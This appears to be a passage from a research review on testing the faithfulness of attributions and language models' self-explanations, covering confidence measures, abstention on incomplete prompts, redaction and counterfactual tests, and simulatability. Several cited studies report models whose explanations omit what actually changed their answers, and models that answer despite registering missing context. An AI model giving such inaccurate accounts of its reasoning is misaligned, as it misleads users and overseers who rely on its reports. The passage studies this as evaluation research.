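The training set also includes images with missing parts. If the visible parts fit four species, the network learns to give each of the four equal probability. This applies the frequency standard from the start of the report in a setting where the true frequencies are known. The network has therefore learned from examples what to output for a bird without a beak.

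To score an attribution, Hesse and colleagues add up its values within each part. They then remove the parts one at a time, record how much the output for the correct species falls, and correlate these drops with the sums. They used this and other tests to evaluate 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods.

They acknowledge that this check treats each part as if it acted alone, so interactions between parts are still a problem even though the images are in-distribution.

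### Do the tests agree?

None of these studies ran every test on the same models, but their results still show that the method that does best on one test may not do best on the others. On Food 101, SmoothGrad and VarGrad swapped places depending on whether the top-ranked pixels were kept or removed before retraining. Even with ROAD's better way of filling in removed pixels, the rankings from removing the most important pixels first and from removing the least important first had a correlation of only about 0.6.

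The results for text also conflict. Attention did well in recursive ROAR on several datasets but was barely better than chance at finding planted articles. DeYoung and colleagues had also found it less comprehensive than LIME on film reviews. Gradient × input did better than random masking on film reviews when Madsen and colleagues retrained RoBERTa, but slightly worse than random in their later tests with masked fine-tuning.

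Some of this disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. Retraining tests depend only on the order of the attribution scores, while the planted-feature share also depends on the sizes of the scores. Comprehensiveness measures the behavior of one trained model, while ROAR measures what a new model can still learn. A high ROAR ranking is therefore weak evidence that an attribution method will have good sufficiency or comprehensiveness on a particular classifier.

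Tests with planted features are most informative when a method fails. If an attribution method can't find the one cue behind nearly every correct prediction, it is hard to trust on ordinary data. Passing is weaker evidence, because a real review contains many weak cues whose meaning depends on other words. Madsen and colleagues also warn that a model may behave very differently on examples with a planted cue, so these tests only show whether a method can detect that kind of cue. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses entirely synthetic settings, acknowledges that such settings may look primitive compared with real data and networks.

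An attribution can also identify the right feature without predicting what happens when that feature changes. For example, it could put all its weight on the articles and still not show how much the model's confidence would change if one "the" became "a". Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to plant more realistic features, but this would not test such predictions.

### Attributions for uncertain predictions

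Attribution quality also varies from one input to another. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, studied its link with epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data. They estimate it from the disagreement among several versions of a model, or among the trees of a random forest:

$$U(x) = \mathrm{Var}_m\bigl[f_m(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

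One study measured stability as the rank correlation between attributions before and after adding noise to tabular data. For random forests explained with SHAP, setting aside the most uncertain half of the inputs raised average stability from 0.74 to 0.78 on wines, from 0.82 to 0.94 on beans and from 0.88 to 0.97 on rice. For a neural network explained with LIME, stability rose on beans and rice but fell slightly on wines, from 0.75 to 0.73.

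Mikriukov and colleagues also report that attributions are less faithful where uncertainty is high. They replaced the top one to five features with their median values and found that the log-odds changed much more for inputs with low uncertainty. This evidence is weaker because inputs with low uncertainty usually have extreme log-odds, and replacing almost any of their features with typical values could change them a lot. Replacing random features in the same inputs would show how much of the difference comes from the attributions.

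Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues found a similar contrast in an earlier study, *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*. They trained sets of models on census data and compared the models' attributions for the same person. Exact Shapley values varied more than five times as much on uncertain inputs as on others. Some of that increase is unavoidable. Shapley values add up to the prediction minus a baseline, so models that make different predictions will usually have different Shapley values.

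Faithfulness, measured as the correlation between a feature's score and the change in the output when that feature is removed, averaged 0.00 on ordinary inputs and −0.01 on uncertain ones. These near-zero averages, which held even for exact Shapley values, suggest that the measure was too crude to detect a difference. The link between uncertainty and unstable attributions is therefore much better supported than the link between uncertainty and unfaithful attributions.

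## Language models' confidence and self-explanations on altered prompts

A chat model can reply that it can't tell whether a film review is positive or negative when too few words are left, whereas a film-review classifier has to pick one. A chat model can also explain its answers in words, without LIME or SHAP. Like attributions, these self-explanations imply something about how the model would respond to a different input, so researchers check them by altering the prompt and asking again.

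### Three measures of confidence

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in three ways, which can disagree about the same answer:

- Token probability is the probability the model gives to the text of its answer, such as the letter "B". It comes from logits, as in a classifier.
- Stated confidence is the percentage the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.
- Agreement across samples is the share of repeated runs that end in the same answer.

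Token probability and agreement between runs can differ when a model reasons before it answers. If seven of ten runs end in "B" and three in "C", agreement on "B" is 0.7, even if the token probability of the final letter is 0.99 in every run. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, observed that models tend to be more confident when they write the explanation before the answer.

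Small models' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same questions. Gemma-3-4B, which was right 15.7% of the time, had an expected calibration error of 49.7% with token probabilities and 78.3% with stated confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The entropy of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence does.

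The models may still contain information about their accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal states, in a direction almost perpendicular to the one that controls stated confidence. Adjusting stated confidence to match that signal greatly reduced calibration error.

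None of the three measures is always best. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Tian and colleagues in which stated confidence did better than token probabilities, and later evaluations in which prompt wording had large effects. The main experiments on incomplete prompts record only the models' answers, so they don't require choosing a confidence measure.

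### Multiple choice without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models the answer options from three multiple-choice datasets and left out the questions. The models beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorized test questions alone did not explain the result. The models seemed to compare the options with one another, and could sometimes work out a suitable question, occasionally the original one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) confirms that many questions in popular benchmarks can be answered from the options alone.

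Some confidence is therefore justified even when the question is removed. If a model gets half of a set of four-option items right from the options alone, an average confidence of 0.5 matches its accuracy, while Feng and colleagues' no-confidence rule would require 0.25. If the model's confidence is 0.9 with the question and 0.5 without it, an attribution that compares the two gives the question a score of only 0.4, which can correctly describe a calibrated model.

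Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested 12 models on 820 questions selected to expose reliance on the options. They found no such reliance when the models saw the full item, so it would be a mistake to conclude that models ignore the question when they have it. Srikanth and Rudinger had reached a similar conclusion about entailment.

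### Missing premises

Mathematics problems are a cleaner test because no answer deserves much confidence under either standard when a necessary number is missing. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) define a missing-premise problem as one that had exactly one valid answer until someone removed a premise. For example, if James runs three sprints three times a week, nobody can work out his total distance without knowing how long each sprint is.

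They made such problems by writing formulas with undefined variables, attaching questions to the wrong story (SVAMP dataset), and removing one number from school problems (GSM8K). They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each response identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for more information. The table gives the percentage of responses that did so. The last column gives the average response length in tokens (words or pieces of words), first for complete GSM8K problems and then for those with a number missing.

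| Model | Undefined variable | Wrong question | Missing number | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 96.3 | 46.9 | 212 → 202 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 85.7 | 92.0 | 53.8 | 148 → 131 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.0 | 98.3 | 44.0 | 246 → 219 |
| s1.1-32B (reasoning) | 18.0 | 57.0 | 16.0 | 1,896 → 5,024 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 6.0 | 84.3 | 16.5 | 1,226 → 3,246 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 76.0 | 93.0 | 23.7 | 384 → 1,516 |
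| o1 (reasoning) | 78.0 | 99.0 | 55.7 | 348 → 838 |

Most reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, did worse than ordinary ones. The fairest comparison is between Qwen2.5 and s1.1, which is the same model with extra training in reasoning. That training cut its abstention rate on questions with missing numbers from 44% to 16%. But o1, also a reasoning model, had the highest abstention rate of all, so reasoning doesn't always have this effect. When DeepSeek R1 was asked for the value of *a* and given no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often identify the missing information early but continue anyway, rereading the question and guessing what the user meant.

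### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *AbstentionBench*, with 20 models and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They made three of the datasets by taking problems from GSM8K, GPQA (graduate-level science) and the mathematics part of MMLU and deleting everything before the final question. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. A response could count as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty or answered only part of the question.

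Model size had almost no effect on abstention, with Llama 3.1 abstaining about equally often at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Abstention varied far more by dataset, from near-perfect on questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average in the two pairs of models that allow a direct comparison. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention stayed flat on GSM8K and fell on another set of mathematics problems.

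They also followed one model, Tülu 3, through its training stages. Learning from example responses and from human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but made it worse where context was missing. They suggest this is because the training examples contained few such prompts. A final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, reduced abstention further.

A model that fails to abstain is not necessarily confident, because it may have doubts and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of uncertainty in reasoning that still ended in a definite answer, often after the model had invented the missing context. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. Models also abstained more often when the system prompt (the standing instructions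 a developer gives a model) described the situations that call for abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying inability to reason about uncertainty, but the improvement is what one would expect if models often detect that context is missing and answer by default.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studies this link directly by measuring four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and using it to predict when they later decline to answer. An abstention rate therefore reflects both a model's confidence and the confidence threshold above which it answers, so it can't be used as a measure of calibration error. Both sets of missing-context results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models.

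### Redacting the words a model names

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, use the willingness to abstain as a test of explanations. For a film review, it works like this:

1. Ask the model for the sentiment, and keep the review only if the answer is correct.
2. Ask it to list the most important words, those without which nobody could determine the sentiment.
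3. Replace these words with "[REDACTED]".
4. Start a fresh session and ask for the sentiment again, with "unknown" as one of the permitted answers. The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the review.

The fresh session prevents the model from seeing its earlier answer and repeating it. The procedure resembles comprehensiveness, but it checks whether the answer changes rather than how much its probability falls. In one variant, the model does the redaction. In another, it edits the text so that the label should reverse, and passes if it gives the new label in a fresh session.

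Madsen and colleagues tested five models on film reviews, entailment (RTE), simple artificial stories (bAbI-1) and reading comprehension (MCTest). Which explanations passed depended on both model and task:

| Self-explanation | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| List of important words | Llama 2 70B on entailment and bAbI-1; Mistral 7B on film reviews | Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B |
| Redaction by the model | Falcon 40B on film reviews and MCTest | Falcon 40B on bAbI-1, where Falcon 7B did better |
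| Edit to reverse the label | Llama 2 and Mistral on film reviews | Falcon on every task |

Rewording the prompts hardly changed the results for Llama 2 70B, so phrasing probably doesn't explain the differences between tasks. But models may name any number of words, and Siegel and colleagues point out that a model could pass the test by listing all of them. Madsen and colleagues did not see models redact whole texts, but a list of a third of the words would still have an unfair advantage over a list of three. Comparing each list with the same number of random words would correct for this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) addresses the same problem for edits by measuring how close each edit stays to the original, as well as whether it flips the prediction.

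### Is "[REDACTED]" a familiar input?

The test assumes that the model interprets "[REDACTED]" as a gap. Madsen and colleagues preferred the marker to deletion, which can leave ungrammatical text, and they warn the model in the prompt that words may be redacted. Llama 2 70B was about equally accurate on complete texts with and without this warning. This shows that the warning does no harm, but the check did not test whether the model handles gaps correctly.

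Madsen and colleagues also argue that a redacted text must be in-distribution if the model wrote it. Since Llama 2 70B got similar results when a program inserted the markers, they conclude that masking causes no problem for that model either. The first step is doubtful because a model can follow an instruction to write text to which it would otherwise assign a very low probability. The similar results could equally mean that both kinds of redacted text cause the same problem.

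Training on large amounts of text probably helps, because redacted documents are common and the marker has an ordinary meaning in them. But people mostly redact names and secrets, and rarely adjectives in film reviews. A model might reasonably interpret "the acting was [REDACTED]" as a censored insult, which would make the marker evidence for "negative". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results with the "unk" token also showed that training on large amounts of text doesn't make every placeholder harmless.

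A model might also answer "unknown" because of the marker itself, much as Pythia answered "unanswerable" more often when Halbe added a few odd words to complete questions. Redacting unimportant words would test this. If the model still answered "unknown" to "[REDACTED] film was superb", its answers to the other redactions would be weak evidence about which words mattered.

### Do explanations mention what changed the answer?

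Another family of tests adds words to the input. Atanasova and colleagues (2023) proposed inserting a random adjective or adverb and, if the prediction changes, checking whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) object that an explanation repeating the whole input always passes. Because the test only considers whether the prediction changes, it also counts a shift in probability from 49% to 51% as important and one from 1% to 49% as unimportant.

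Their correlational counterfactual test measures the size of the shift by the total variation distance between the label probabilities before ($P$) and after ($Q$) the insertion:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_k |P_k - Q_k|$$

The score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, computed over many insertions. In one example, a text describes horses pulling a carriage, and the model judges whether the text implies that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted the probabilities by 0.7, and the explanation mentioned the word, as it should.

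These are results for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Dataset | Influential words left out of the explanation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (e-SNLI) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Spotting the absurd sentence (ComVE) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for ECQA scored best on the older test, but their correlation is close to zero because they repeat much of the question, including inserted words that had no effect.

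A 2025 follow-up by Siegel and colleagues covers 75 models and records whether the top label changed instead of measuring the probability shift. This version needs no probabilities and accounts for 92% of the variance in the original scores. They also found that both versions are flawed because their scores depend on how common influential words are. Suppose explanations mention 80% of the words that change the answer and 20% of those that don't. The correlation is 0.60 if half of all insertions change the answer, but only about 0.17 if 1.4% do, which was the actual share for one large model on ComVE. Their remedy, F-AUROC, avoids this dependence by using explanations requested at different lengths to measure how well a mention separates influential words from the rest.

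Larger models scored better on every measure but still had striking failures. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model assigned 99.8% probability to "neutral" when asked whether an old man sweeping the ground was outdoors. Adding the seemingly irrelevant word "greyish" before "building" changed its answer to "entailment", with 93.8% probability, and its explanation did not mention the added word.

### From words to concepts

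Explanations usually refer to ideas, such as a patient's age, that may be spread over several words. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore test whole concepts. GPT-4o edits a question to change or remove one concept, and the model under study answers each version 50 times. The concept's effect is the average KL divergence between the answers to the edited and original questions. Matton and colleagues then correlate these effects with how often the explanations cite each concept. The table shows the correlations, with 90% credible intervals, for 30 questions per dataset.

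| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias (BBQ) | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model scored highest on both datasets, but the intervals overlap so much that this is poor evidence against Siegel and colleagues' finding that larger models do better. The individual cases are more informative. On a question about a collapsed cheerleader, her mental status had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

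GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" when asked whether a rich man or a low-income man was incompetent, and it cited the ambiguity of the question. When an edit removed the information about wealth, it often chose one of the men. The edited question was no less ambiguous, so ambiguity can't have been the only reason for the original answer. Matton and colleagues attribute the original caution to safety training, which the explanation didn't mention. Toker and colleagues likewise found that proprietary models respond much less to changes in demographic concepts, probably because of post-training.

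*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a clinical successor, deletes the relevant text and records only whether the answer changes. This takes fewer resources and is easier to interpret, but without realistic edits, damaged prompts are a problem again.

### Predicting answers from explanations

An explanation can also mention the right things and still leave a reader with wrong expectations. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) test for this with counterfactual simulatability. A person reads a model's explanation and infers its answers to related questions, and precision is the share of these inferences that match the model's actual answers. In their example, GPT-4 explains that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it says that it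 isn't.

On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Whether the model explained before or after answering made no clear difference. Precision was almost uncorrelated (0.012) with how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more accurate.

These percentages lack a baseline, since a reader might guess many of the answers without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supply one. Other language models predict the answers with and without the explanation, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

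$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, this normalized simulatability gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

They also avoid artificial edits by using real records, such as another patient's, that differ from the original in at most two features. They object that random insertions and unconstrained rewrites make inputs less like natural data, and that Matton and colleagues' method produced medically inconsistent cases when they applied it to cancer records.

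Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was between 11% and 37%. It grew steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary ones. It was lowest on moral dilemmas (6%) and highest on diabetes records (43%). In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved into the men when the sexes were swapped.

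Much of the gain does not depend on self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Another model's explanation provided roughly 90% of the gain, perhaps because models tend to weigh such features in similar ways. The remaining difference was statistically significant in all five families and is better evidence than the total gain that models have some access to their own reasons.

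Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations help both people and model judges predict a model's behavior, though how much they help depends on how the altered questions are constructed. These results are more encouraging than those of Mills and colleagues for attention scores and integrated gradients, which give each word a score and can't express a rule or an interaction the way a sentence can.

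Mayne and colleagues also report an early finding that higher stated confidence went with a larger gain from the explanation. They found this correlation on natural records, so it doesn't show that stated confidence would flag bad explanations on incomplete prompts.

### When the interface hides probabilities

Many commercial models return only text. Redaction, the simplified correlational test and simulatability still work with these models because they need only the model's answers, but temperature scaling and MCal, as described earlier, need logits.

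Repeated sampling can replace token probabilities, but detecting small effects this way takes many runs. If a model gives an answer about half the time, the difference between two agreement rates, each estimated from 50 runs, has a standard error of 0.10. If removing a word lowers the rate by 0.05, that effect would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise, and reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 5,000 runs of each version. Matton and colleagues reduce the number of runs needed by pooling data across questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

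A single run is even less reliable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, partly because outputs vary from run to run and can change with small differences in wording. An answer that changes after redaction may therefore have changed by chance. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness by running two models repeatedly. Even someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would achieve a gain of only 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% its explanations provided. Randomness accounts for some of the errors but not most of them. Checking the redaction test in the same way would only require running the model repeatedly on the unredacted text to see how often its answer changes.
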